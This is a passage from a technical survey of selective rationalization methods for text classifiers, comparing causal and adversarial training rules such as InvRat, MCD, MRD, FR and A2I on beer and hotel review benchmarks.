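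These experiments did not score rationales, and they trained only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, so they support the principle behind InvRat more than InvRat itself. Negative results need the same caution. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical form of IRM can miss the right invariance even in very simple problems and end up worse than ordinary training. The paper attributes this mainly to the difference between the practical penalty and the full formulation. InvRat uses a different penalty, so the result does not carry over directly. The paper also finds that IRM is extremely fragile to sampling, which is more worrying for InvRat because InvRat has to estimate a gap that may be tiny. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) similarly calls IRM "doubly underspecified" because training covers only some environments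 and only finitely many examples from each.

Even when environments differ sharply, IRM can accept a classifier that relies on a spurious feature. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating freely written rationales, includes a counterexample in which the environments are created by masking such a feature in half of the data. One classifier can use the feature when it is visible and other evidence when it is masked. This classifier is optimal in both environments, so IRM does not reject it. InvRat has the same weakness because a rationale may reveal its environment. Both predictors can then identify the environment from the mask, so the environment label adds no information.

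InvRat can also discourage the extractor from selecting true evidence, because it assumes that such evidence relates to the label in the same way in every environment. If annotators judged an insult more harshly in one dialect than in another, knowing the dialect would help to predict the label from that insult, and InvRat would penalize the extractor for selecting it. This could be one reason why Chuang and colleagues' extractor left out some offensive words, although they did not test this explanation.

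InvRat also needs someone to supply the environments. Chang and colleagues say it can rule out unwanted features without knowing their exact pattern in advance. That is true of the extractor, but they built the beer environments from ratings of the aspects they wanted it to ignore. They suggest beer brand as another possible grouping, which would require less knowledge of the spurious feature, but did not use it in these experiments. Liu and colleagues object that any such grouping can address only a limited set of features chosen beforehand.

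### Inferring the environments

When the environments are unknown, a model might infer them. *ZIN* (2022) searches for the division of the data that maximizes the invariance penalty, then trains a classifier to be invariant across it. The division has to depend on additional information about each example. Otherwise, the search could separate reviews whose smell sentence matches the smell score from those where it doesn't, and the correct rationale would look like the most unstable feature. The paper also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this approach to succeed.

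No method from 2025 or 2026 seems to infer environments for extracting rationales from text. The closest work extracts rationales from graphs, such as molecules, where a rationale is a part of the graph. *Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) collects the unselected parts after each round of training and infers environments from them. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) groups its representations of the unstable features with K-means clustering. *Towards Effective Graph Rationalization via Boosting Environment Diversity* (2024) uses "environment" differently, to mean the unselected part of a single graph.

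Applying this approach to text risks circularity. If an extractor wrongly selected the palate sentence, the smell sentence would be in the unselected text. Environments inferred from that text might then reflect differences in smell, and training could reinforce the mistake. *Soft causal learning for generalized molecule property prediction* (2025) adds that environments are hard to identify in molecules, and that a model that uses only the invariant part can perform worse than one that also uses the part's surroundings.

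For text, *UNMASK* (2026) comes closest to removing the manual work. It searches for shortcuts in a classifier, tests whether they affect its predictions, and uses them to build balanced groups of training examples without human annotation. In principle, groups that differ in how reliable a shortcut is could serve as environments for InvRat. However, *UNMASK* evaluates the debiased classifiers on accuracy for the worst-performing group, not on rationale quality.

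## Causal selection rules that need no environment labels

Invariant rationalization (InvRat) needs environment labels, but four later methods do not. Each starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and uses it to derive a way to distinguish true evidence from text that merely correlates with the label. The graphs are assumptions, and each method depends heavily on whether beer reviews fit its graph.

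### Adjusting for a hidden common cause

In *Interventional Rationalization*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a hidden variable C influences both the text and the selection of the rationale. Their example is a model that reads the facts of a criminal case and predicts the charge. Intentional homicide is more common than manslaughter, and descriptions of both mention violence and death. The model can therefore select the words about violence, predict intentional homicide and miss the words showing that the defendant was only negligent.

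Their method, Inter_RAT, uses the backdoor adjustment from causal inference. It works out the effect of the text separately for each value of C, then averages the results according to how common each value is:

P(Z | do(X)) = Σᵢ P(Z | X, K = g(X, cᵢ)) P(cᵢ)

Here X is the text, Z is the rationale and cᵢ is one possible value of C. The function g combines X and cᵢ into a context vector K. The term do(X) means setting the text from outside, which removes the influence of C on it.

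Nobody can observe C, so Yue and colleagues let the labels stand in for it, with one vector cᵢ per label. The probability of selecting token j becomes

P(mⱼ | do(X)) = softmax(W₁ f(xⱼ) + W₂ Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ P(cᵢ))

where mⱼ is the mask value for the token, f(xⱼ) is the encoder's vector for it, λᵢ is its similarity to the label vector cᵢ, P(cᵢ) is that label's share of the data, and W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. Taking the average inside the softmax is an approximation that saves computation. The predictor gets a similar adjustment, because a length target longer than the true evidence forces the extractor to add other words. Otherwise training minimises the usual prediction loss and mask penalties.

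No term in this loss penalises a spurious word, and the adjustment changes only what goes into the selection. The labels are a rough proxy for a hidden cause such as a beer's brand, and adjusting for a proxy generally leaves some of the confounding in place. The label shares still affect the results. In the data on beer appearance, positive reviews outnumber negative ones by about 20 to 1, and Yue and colleagues got worse rationales when they treated the two as equally common.

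### Comparing the rationale with the full text

In *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), Liu and colleagues begin with a more specific graph. A good brand tends to improve both a beer's smell and its taste, and so the sentences about them. The smell sentence determines the smell score. The taste sentence doesn't influence that score but still predicts it, through the path

taste sentence ← brand → smell sentence → smell score

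Someone who has read the smell sentence learns nothing more about the score from the taste sentence. In causal graph terms, the smell sentence d-separates the taste sentence from the score, meaning it blocks every path between them. The paper proves that a rationale d-separates the unselected text from the label exactly when it contains all of the label's direct causes. The proof assumes that the label has no causal effect on the text.

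From this the researchers derive the minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion. If the unselected text adds nothing, the label has the same distribution given the rationale as given the whole text. The extractor therefore minimises

D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z) ) + Ω(M)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Ω(M) is the usual penalty on long or scattered masks.

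Training alternates between two steps. The predictor learns the label from full texts and from rationales, which gives estimates of the two distributions. The extractor then changes its selection so that the prediction from the rationale moves closer to the prediction from the full text. The label no longer trains the extractor directly.

With exact probabilities, MCD and maximum mutual information (MMI) rank rationales identically, although Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative to MMI. Averaged over the data, MCD's divergence equals H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X). The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so minimising the divergence means minimising H(Y | Z), just as MMI does. Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from how it is trained. One likely source is that the predictor also learns from full texts, so a poor early selection harms it less.

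The objective also falls short of the theorem, because training can measure only statistical independence, which doesn't guarantee d-separation. For example, if the taste sentence always agreed with the smell sentence, selecting the taste sentence alone would bring the divergence to zero.

### Measuring what the text loses

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, keep the same graph but focus on the text that remains after the rationale is removed (X∖Z). They argue that penalties such as InvRat's are hard to balance against MMI. With a weak penalty, the extractor still gains by moving from a neutral sentence to a spurious one, while a strong penalty can outweigh the prediction loss, and neutral text may then compete with real evidence. They want a rule that rewards neither spurious nor neutral text.

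Deleting the taste sentence leaves the label's distribution unchanged as long as the smell sentence remains, and the same is true of deleting a neutral sentence. Deleting the smell sentence changes it. Under the maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD) criterion, the extractor minimises

−D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X∖Z) ) + Ω(M)

The predictor learns to predict the label from full texts and from what remains after the extractor removes some words. The extractor learns to remove the words whose absence changes the prediction most.

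MCD and MRD closely resemble the two deletion measures in *ERASER*. MCD trains for a form of sufficiency and MRD for a form of comprehensiveness, so neither measure would be an independent test of the method that optimises it.

MRD also gives up the main attraction of select-then-predict models, the guarantee that the prediction depends only on the rationale. Its objective never trains the predictor on rationales, so nothing ensures that the predictor works well on the rationale alone. Restoring the guarantee would require training a new classifier on only the selected words, as FRESH does. However, the 2024 paper's stated goal is to explain how texts relate to labels rather than to explain a particular model.

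### Flipping one token at a time

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) keep MMI and add a causal term in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*. In their method, causal rationalization (CR), an imagined person marks the important words in a text and then chooses the label from those words alone. A marked word matters if leaving it unmarked would have changed the label. They define CPNSⱼ, the conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency, as the probability that the label is y under the actual selection but would change if the choice about token j were reversed.

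Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so estimating CPNSⱼ requires assumptions. The observed label must be the one that the actual selection produces, and the text must contain everything that affects both the selection and the label. Under these two conditions,

CPNSⱼ ≥ max(0, P(y | Z) − P(y | Z with token j flipped))

The difference in probability equals CPNSⱼ exactly if, in addition, reversing a correct choice can never turn a wrong label into the right one. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this holds during training, so they use the lower bound. For a selected token, it is the drop in the predictor's confidence when that token disappears. Both networks minimise

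L(y, ŷ) + λ δ(Z) − μ × (average of log(1 + CPNSⱼ) over sampled tokens)

where L is the cross-entropy between the label y and the prediction ŷ, δ penalises long rationales, and λ and μ are weights. At each step the extractor selects a rationale, and the algorithm flips a random sample of the selected tokens one at a time and runs the predictor on every version. Sampling reduces the cost, but the method still scales poorly to long texts.

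### The rules applied to one review

Liu and colleagues (2023) give probabilities for a small example. A beer review has one sentence about smell, one about taste and a neutral one about the bottle, and its label is the smell score. Half of all beers come from a good brand. The smell and taste sentences are each positive with probability 0.9 for a good brand and 0.1 for any other, and the score agrees with the smell sentence 90% of the time. The taste sentence then agrees with the score 75.6% of the time, entirely because of the brand.

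The table shows how each rule scores five possible rationales, without the length penalty. In the CR row, each sentence counts as one token, and the values include only the causal term. They are for a review in which the score and both informative sentences are positive. The last row shows the results the backdoor adjustment would give if the brand were known. Each is the probability of a high score when someone sets the selected sentences to positive.

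| | Smell | Taste | Neutral | Smell and taste | Smell and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI, H(Y \| Z) (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.556 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| MCD (lower is better) | 0 | 0.231 | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| MRD divergence (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.231 |
| CR, causal term (higher is better) | 0.336 | 0.228 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| Adjustment for a known brand | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

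When only one sentence fits, every rule selects the smell sentence, including plain MMI. The rules differ in how they treat the taste sentence. MMI and MCD score it clearly higher than the neutral one, so an extractor that starts on the neutral sentence may move to the taste sentence and get stuck there. CR's term has the same problem as long as the smell sentence is missing. MRD and the adjustment for a known brand give the taste sentence no credit. Inter_RAT has no access to the brand, however, and its learned weights could favour either sentence.

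When the rationale has room for two sentences, MRD selects the spurious taste sentence along with the smell sentence. Once the smell sentence is gone, the taste sentence is the best remaining clue to the score, so removing both loses more information about the score than removing the smell sentence and the neutral one. MMI and MCD don't distinguish between the taste and neutral sentences as the second choice, while CR's causal term favours the neutral one. The standard F1 score doesn't measure this difference, because it counts spurious and neutral words as equally wrong.

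None of these rules can distinguish a cause from an effect. In the previous section's example, a review's closing verdict depended on the smell score and predicted it as accurately as the smell sentence did. Within the first environment, swapping the smell sentence and the verdict leaves every probability unchanged, so MCD, MRD and CR give them equal scores. Any other rule that uses only those probabilities would do the same.

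The 2023 paper excludes such cases by assuming that the label doesn't affect the text, on the grounds that annotators read a review before labelling it. But on BeerAdvocate the reviewer writes the text and gives the scores, so a general impression of the beer could influence every sentence and score. The taste sentence would then carry information about the smell score that the smell sentence lacks, and deleting the taste sentence would change the label's distribution. That would undermine the derivations of both MCD and MRD.

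The example also assumes exact probabilities, whereas the real methods rely on a neural predictor that may have learned a shortcut. If the predictor's full-text predictions depend on taste, MCD rewards a rationale that reproduces those predictions, and MRD rewards one whose removal disrupts them.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of Chang and colleagues' punctuation test on beer reviews, planting a comma or full stop that matched the label 80% of the time. For aroma, the plain extractor selected 97.4% of the planted marks and CR selected 37.9%. For palate, they selected 55.7% and 3.0%. The causal term clearly helped, since the same model without it selected 97.6% for aroma and 23.2% for palate, but CR still selected over a third of the aroma marks. InvRat selected 40.3% for aroma and 7.2% for palate, even though the researchers built its environments from estimated aspect ratings, which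 have no obvious connection to the punctuation.

### Scores on beer and hotel reviews

The F1 scores below are for rationales covering about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text, in that order. The models use small recurrent encoders. The second and third columns both give the plain extractor's scores, the second from Yue and colleagues and the third from the 2024 paper on MRD.

| | Plain extractor, Yue and colleagues | Plain extractor, 2024 | Inter_RAT | MCD | MRD |
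|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 23.6 / 42.0 / 30.5 | 60.0 / 73.5 / 70.3 | 54.6 / 68.6 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 82.3 / 73.4 | 65.7 / 84.1 / 73.5 |
| Beer, aroma | 37.6 / 43.5 / 36.4 | 43.5 / 67.7 / 53.9 | 51.1 / 52.8 / 49.6 | 65.8 / 72.8 / 60.4 | 68.1 / 73.6 / 61.2 |
| Beer, palate | 24.0 / 27.8 / 22.6 | 52.4 / 47.0 / 34.0 | 40.2 / 36.4 / 32.8 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 42.9 | 63.5 / 54.1 / 43.0 |
| Hotel, location | – | 51.4 / 47.0 / 28.2 | 36.4 / 32.9 / 28.1 | 52.7 / 47.3 / 34.8 | 54.4 / 48.6 / 39.5 |
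| Hotel, service | – | 43.1 / 40.4 / 21.1 | 32.4 / 31.7 / 28.7 | 44.7 / 41.4 / 32.5 | 46.3 / 44.0 / 35.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | – | 35.6 / 30.1 / 23.2 | 33.4 / 31.3 / 26.4 | 35.9 / 30.8 / 25.5 | 36.6 / 31.7 / 28.9 |

The plain extractor's two columns differ by up to 39.8 points, more than any later method gains over the 2024 figures. Much of the difference may be because Yue and colleagues trained on the original, heavily positive reviews, whereas the 2024 study balanced the two classes.

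Inter_RAT's early gains are hard to trust. It beat the first set of plain-extractor scores by 8.6 to 31.0 points, and beat InvRat by an average of 10.5 points on appearance, 14.0 on aroma and 1.4 on palate. But the 2024 study copied Inter_RAT's beer scores from the original paper, and the study's own plain extractor beat them in eight of nine settings. The plain extractor also beat Inter_RAT in six of nine settings on the hotel reviews, for which the original paper had no Inter_RAT scores to copy. A 2025 comparison by Liu and colleagues, covered in the next section, also often places Inter_RAT below the plain extractor.

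MCD's advantage also shrinks. On the beer reviews, MCD beat the 2023 paper's baseline, Yue and colleagues' plain scores, by 20 to 43 points. Its lead over the 2024 scores is 0.7 to 22.3 points. Among the baselines run specifically for the 2023 paper, the strongest was folded rationalization (FR), in which the extractor and the predictor share an encoder. MCD beat FR by 2.7 to 13.7 points.

MRD has the best-supported gains. It beat the 2024 plain extractor in all 18 settings, by a median of 5.8 points, and it beat MCD in all 18 too, though usually by less than four points. Its three largest gains over the plain extractor (24.6, 14.7 and 11.3 points) came in settings where the plain extractor's results varied widely between random seeds, so MRD may have helped there mainly by avoiding failed runs. On hotel cleanliness at 10%, a method that adds noise to the rationales during training scored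 37.6, a point higher than MRD.

Some of the scores are close to the maximum. Annotators marked 18.5% of the text for beer appearance, so a rationale covering 10% of the text can't score much above 70 even if every word is right, and MRD scores 65.7.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated CR with BERT encoders on short beer reviews, selecting the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. With the penalty that favours unbroken phrases, adding the causal term raised F1 from 32.9 to 39.0 for appearance, from 37.7 to 49.1 for aroma and from 35.2 to 38.1 for palate. Without that penalty, the gains were 1.2, 8.9 and 2.9 points. On hotel location, the gain was 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs.

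Tuning a baseline could matter as much as adding the causal term. When Zhang and colleagues lowered FR's learning rate, its F1 on palate rose from 22.4 to 31.8, well above the 26.5 that CR scored without the phrase penalty. FR's accuracy also improved. On the reviews with planted punctuation, all three retuned versions of FR agreed better with annotators than CR did, though usually with lower accuracy.

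MCD's most dramatic result came with a pretrained encoder, BERT. It scored 87.1 on beer appearance, compared with 14.7 for the plain extractor and 29.8 for FR. But these models used a subset of reviews that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken the correlations between aspects. On the same subset with small recurrent encoders, FR scored 82.8 and MCD 80.1. So most of the difference with BERT probably comes from more stable training, or from signals that the extractor creates, rather than from rejecting correlated sentences. Liu and colleagues (2023) caution that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning.

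### What agreement with annotators can show

The papers on MCD and MRD call overlap with human rationales a robust measure of whether a rationale is causal, because annotators assign the label by looking at the causal features. In the beer data, however, annotators marked the sentences that discuss each aspect, while the scores came from the reviewers. F1 therefore measures whether the extractor found the right topic. A high F1 is good evidence that the extractor avoids one error, selecting the taste sentence for the smell score, but it doesn't establish that the selected words caused the score or that the assumed graph is correct.

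The test data also contain few negative reviews, with only 13 among the 936 annotated for appearance, and 29 and 20 for the other two beer aspects. A method could fail on nearly all the negative reviews without much effect on its average. Yue and colleagues checked the two classes separately for appearance and found that Inter_RAT's rationales were somewhat better for positive reviews, but its rationales for negative reviews were still better than InvRat's.

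Yue and colleagues also evaluated Inter_RAT on criminal cases, which have no annotated rationales. Three annotators trained in both law and computer science rated rationales for 100 cases on usefulness, completeness and fluency. Inter_RAT averaged 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for InvRat and 4.14 for ChatGPT. It predicted the charge with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the plain extractor. The higher accuracy is consistent with the claim that Inter_RAT relies less on shortcuts, but it doesn't show which shortcuts the model dropped.

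### Dropping MMI without a causal graph

In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) replace the MMI criterion for a different reason. Once a rationale contains most of the evidence, adding the rest barely improves the prediction, so MMI rewards the extractor little for finding it. To show this, they replaced varying shares of the human rationales for beer aroma with random words from the same reviews. Once more than 60% of the human rationale was present, adding more of it reduced the predictor's loss more slowly.

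Their method, N2R, has the extractor minimise

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

where Enc(Z) is the predictor's internal vector for the rationale and ‖·‖₂ is the length of that vector. Networks tend to produce longer vectors for inputs that they have learned to use. The predictor still learns from the label in the ordinary way.

When rationales covered about 15% of the text, N2R raised F1 over the plain extractor from 66.5 to 72.7 for beer appearance, from 65.8 to 68.7 for aroma, from 46.8 to 48.6 for hotel service and from 35.6 to 39.8 for cleanliness. Adding the MMI loss back raised the four scores further, to 75.2, 71.3, 49.5 and 40.4, so in these experiments supplementing MMI worked better than abandoning it.

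N2R makes no causal assumption and does nothing to exclude spurious features. The vector is long for any feature the network has learned to use, so if the predictor relies on the taste sentence, N2R rewards the extractor for selecting it.

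## Spurious correlations that the extractor itself creates

Causal selection rules are meant to exclude correlations that are already in the data. A select-then-predict model can also create new ones, because the extractor processes the whole text before selecting the predictor's input. If the extractor selects a full stop from positive beer reviews but omits full stops from negative ones, the predictor can learn to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review. Cleaning the data would not prevent this, because full stops are equally common in both kinds of review.

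### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

Take 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all of which contain full stops (the numbers are invented). Early in training the extractor selects almost at random, and its rationales happen to include a full stop for 300 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones. Then

P(positive | the text contains a full stop) = 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5

P(positive | the extractor selected a full stop) = 300 / 500 = 0.6

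The predictor trains only on the rationales, so it becomes more likely to predict "positive" when it receives a full stop. The extractor has the full text and can tell positive reviews from negative ones, so it can now lower the loss by selecting full stops from more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones. If this continues, the full stop eventually predicts the label perfectly.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues write the problem as

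Y ⊥ T, but not Y ⊥ T | g

where T is a meaningless pattern and g is the extractor. Earlier work treated the predictor's training pairs as samples from P(Y, Z), but they come from P(Y, Z | g). Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make the condition more exact. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words found there, and Eᵥ a variable that is 1 when the extractor selects exactly those positions. A rationale "encodes" the label if Y still depends on Eᵥ once the words a are known. The fact of selection then carries information that the selected words lack.

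Training can favour such a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* for jointly trained models with a penalty that grows with the length of the rationale. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than input features, the best solution selects at most one feature. In their example, a model selects a single pixel from an image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identifies the digit with 96% accuracy because the pixel's position encodes it. Many beer-review models aim for a preset length instead, so the proof does not cover them exactly, but one of the tokens they select is enough to carry a code.

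Such a code could also hide a bias that debiasing was supposed to remove. For example, an extractor could recognise nurses by the word "she" but select only a comma as the rationale, which would then contain no trace of gender. The empty rationales for harmless tweets may have been such a code. Invariant rationalization cannot exclude a code that predicts the label equally well in every environment.

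### Degeneration and the remedies before 2025

Researchers first described this failure as degeneration, in which the extractor and predictor settle on meaningless tokens. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of an extractor that selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The rationale is short and sufficient to predict the label, but it does not explain the label.

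The same paper made degeneration worse by giving the extractor the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. With 10% of each beer review selected, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, while the precision of the rationales for appearance fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. The remedy was the three-player design, which Brandl and colleagues later tested. If the rationale is only a full stop, its adversary can still predict the label from the unselected text. The extractor therefore pays a penalty of

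max(0, L_p − L_c + h)

where L_p is the loss of the predictor that receives the rationale, L_c is the adversary's loss, and h is the required margin between them. This restored precision to 85.7% and kept accuracy at 86.2%. It helps less when the extractor does not receive a predicted label. In a later comparison on beer reviews, the three-player model scored 4.6 points below the plain extractor on appearance and within a point of it on aroma and palate.

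That comparison comes from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which explains why training gets stuck. Suppose sentence A is better evidence than sentence B. The loss is 1 if the extractor selects A and the predictor has learned A, and 2 if both have settled on B. It is 10 if the extractor selects A while the predictor knows only B, and 20 if the extractor selects B while the predictor knows only A. Once both have settled on B, neither can lower the loss by switching to A alone.

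For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the probability of selecting A. When the predictor is the best one for each probability, the loss is the minimum of many such linear functions, so it is concave. Its minima therefore lie at probabilities 0 and 1, and always selecting B can be one of them.

Yu and colleagues propose A2R (attention-to-rationale), which Brandl and colleagues tested as "rationale-to-attention". Its extractor learns from a predictor that reads the whole text with soft weights, so it also gets feedback about sentences it rarely selects. After training, A2R keeps only one of its two predictors, the one that receives the rationale. On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance.

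Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced folded rationalization (FR), which uses one encoder for both the extractor and the predictor. They had noticed that the plain extractor did best when the predictor learned about five times more slowly than the extractor, which gave the predictor less chance to fit the extractor's early mistakes. A shared encoder makes both learn at the same speed, and it processes full texts as well as rationales. With rationales of similar length, FR raised F1 from 72.3 to 82.8 on appearance, from 58.1 to 73.4 on aroma and from 65.5 to 67.0 on palate.

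The FR paper also includes a proof that, at the optimum, the predictor gives the same output for every uninformative rationale. The proof is not convincing. It relies on equal predictions implying equal masks and equal masks implying equal encodings, but different masks can produce the same prediction, and different encodings can produce the same mask.

The experiments are better evidence. Before joint training, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor for 20 rounds on the first sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance. The FR study repeated this and added a harder start, in which the extractor had already learned to signal the label by selecting or omitting the first token. The table gives accuracy, then rationale F1.

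| | Plain extractor | A2R | FR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, predictor trained on first sentence | 76.8 / 11.0 | 80.0 / 46.3 | 85.5 / 70.6 |
| Palate, predictor trained on first sentence | 75.6 / 0.6 | 76.7 / 0.6 | 83.1 / 52.9 |
| Palate, extractor trained to signal | 87.6 / 8.8 | – | 84.8 / 51.0 |

In the last row, the plain extractor has the higher accuracy but almost worthless rationales, so one can't detect the problem from accuracy. FR recovered in all three cases. FR selected tokens while A2R selected whole sentences, which may explain part of FR's lead in the first two rows. A2R's failure on palate may have a separate cause, since a version that used only soft attention also failed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the long initial training left the predictor with gradients too small to learn from.

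Other remedies change the predictor's input or add competing extractors. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) adds noise to the rationales, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful extractor and predictor can develop a common code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) makes extractors for the true class compete with extractors for the wrong one. An extractor gains little by selecting a full stop, because the opposing extractor can find one just as easily. In scores collected by the FR paper, this method raised F1 by three to four points on appearance and palate but lowered it from 57.3 to 40.1 on aroma.

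### What a predictor can learn from random fragments

Liu and colleagues tested whether a predictor can learn from rationales that contain little evidence. They removed the prediction loss from the extractor's training and kept only the penalties on length and scattered words, so the extractor selected an essentially random tenth of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments to judge aroma reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments.

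They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. The 58% probably understates the evidence in the fragments, because a model trained on complete reviews may do badly on fragments simply because they are incomplete. The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, so the predictor may have memorised individual fragments rather than learned a general code like the full stop. Memorising is still harmful during joint training, because if the predictor fits bad rationales, the extractor gets no training signal to select better ones.

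### Training against an attacker

Their remedy, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), adds a second extractor, the attacker, which looks for fragments that make the predictor give the wrong answer. For two classes, each round of training works as follows:

1. The extractor selects a rationale Z from a review, and the attacker selects a fragment Z_A from the same review.
2. The extractor and predictor change to predict the correct label from Z.
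3. The predictor also changes to give each label a probability of 0.5 when it receives Z_A. The attacker stays fixed during this step.
4. The extractor and predictor then stay fixed while the attacker changes to make the predictor give the opposite label.

In terms of the cross-entropy H_c and the predictor's output f_p, the losses are

Extractor and predictor: H_c(Y, f_p(Z))

Predictor only: H_c([0.5, 0.5], f_p(Z_A))

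Attacker: H_c(1 − Y, f_p(Z_A))

If the predictor has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can flip the prediction by selecting a full stop from a negative review. The predictor then learns to be less certain about full stops, and the extractor gains less by selecting them. Genuine praise is harder for the attacker to find in a negative review than a full stop. The attacker needs no attribute labels, unlike the adversaries that hide gender or nationality.

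Some negative reviews do contain praise, however, and the attacker can use it. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this weakens real evidence. If the extractor selects a phrase from a share p of positive reviews and the attacker selects it from a share q of negative ones, the predictor's confidence that the phrase is positive settles at

1 − q / (2p + 2q)

A truly positive phrase should appear at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, so p ≥ q and the confidence stays at 0.75 or above. But the same formula applies to the full stop. If p and q are both 1, the predictor is still 75% confident that a full stop means "positive", when 50% would be undecided.

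The attacker can still help, because it changes which selection has the lower loss. With the attacker, selecting the full stop from a positive review gives a loss of −ln 0.75 = 0.288, whereas without it the loss could fall to zero. For a phrase with q at a tenth of p, the confidence is 0.955 and the loss is 0.047, so training now favors switching to the phrase.

### How much A2I improved the rationales

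Liu and colleagues used the version of the beer data that Lei and colleagues had filtered to weaken correlations between aspects. They added A2I to both the plain extractor and FR. The table gives rationale F1 with small recurrent encoders, and the percentages are the approximate share of the text that the models selected.

| | Inter_RAT | Plain extractor | Plain with A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
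| Beer appearance, 10% | 41.6 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer appearance, 20% | 48.0 | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Beer appearance, 30% | 59.0 | 65.7 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Beer aroma, 10% | 60.2 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer aroma, 20% | 55.5 | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Beer aroma, 30% | 50.2 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 55.1 |
| Beer palate, 10% | 48.2 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
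| Beer palate, 20% | 49.4 | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |
| Beer palate, 30% | 41.7 | 41.5 | 43.7 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| Hotel location, 10% | 39.1 | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service, 10% | 37.2 | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness, 10% | 34.9 | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

A2I raised F1 in every row, typically by four or five points for the plain extractor and two or three for FR. The smallest gains were 0.9 points for the plain extractor (palate at 20%) and 0.2 for FR (hotel location). All the text experiments used a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that twelve settings are enough to rule out luck, but nine of the twelve reuse the same three beer datasets. The improvement across all rows is decent evidence that A2I helps, but a gain of a point or two in any one row is too small to count as such evidence by itself.

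The hotel results deserve less weight, although they include the largest gain, from 33.5 to 47.1. Their scores for the plain extractor and FR come from the 2022 FR paper rather than from new runs. In the 2024 study of maximum remaining discrepancy, the plain extractor scored much higher on the same hotel aspects with rationales of about the same length. A2I's gains over that extractor would be 0.3, 4.0 and 0.8 points.

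Inter_RAT, which adjusts for a hidden common cause, fell below the plain extractor in eight of the twelve rows, by up to 24 points. Such a method has less to correct in filtered data, and Liu and colleagues found Inter_RAT's training very unstable. It also does nothing specific to stop the extractor from creating spurious correlations itself.

With BERT encoders, A2I raised FR's score from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. Causal rationalization (CR), the token-flipping method, scored 28.0, 39.0 and 26.5. All these scores are far below those with small encoders, partly because the BERT runs left out the penalty on scattered words. Poor rationales from pretrained models are a wider problem, and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate framework to address it.

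In the graph experiments, a rationale is a set of nodes, and the results are averages over five seeds. On one dataset, A2I raised F1 from 36.4 to 40.0 for the plain extractor and from 39.6 to 42.3 for FR. On the other, it raised F1 from 43.2 to 44.6 for the plain extractor and from 44.3 to 46.1 for FR. Each gain is smaller than the standard deviation of the model without A2I, which ranged from 3.6 to 5.2 points.

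Liu and colleagues also compared A2I with Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. They either gave Llama two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the labels.

| | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Plain with A2I, 10% | FR with A2I, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
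| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 | 39.4 |

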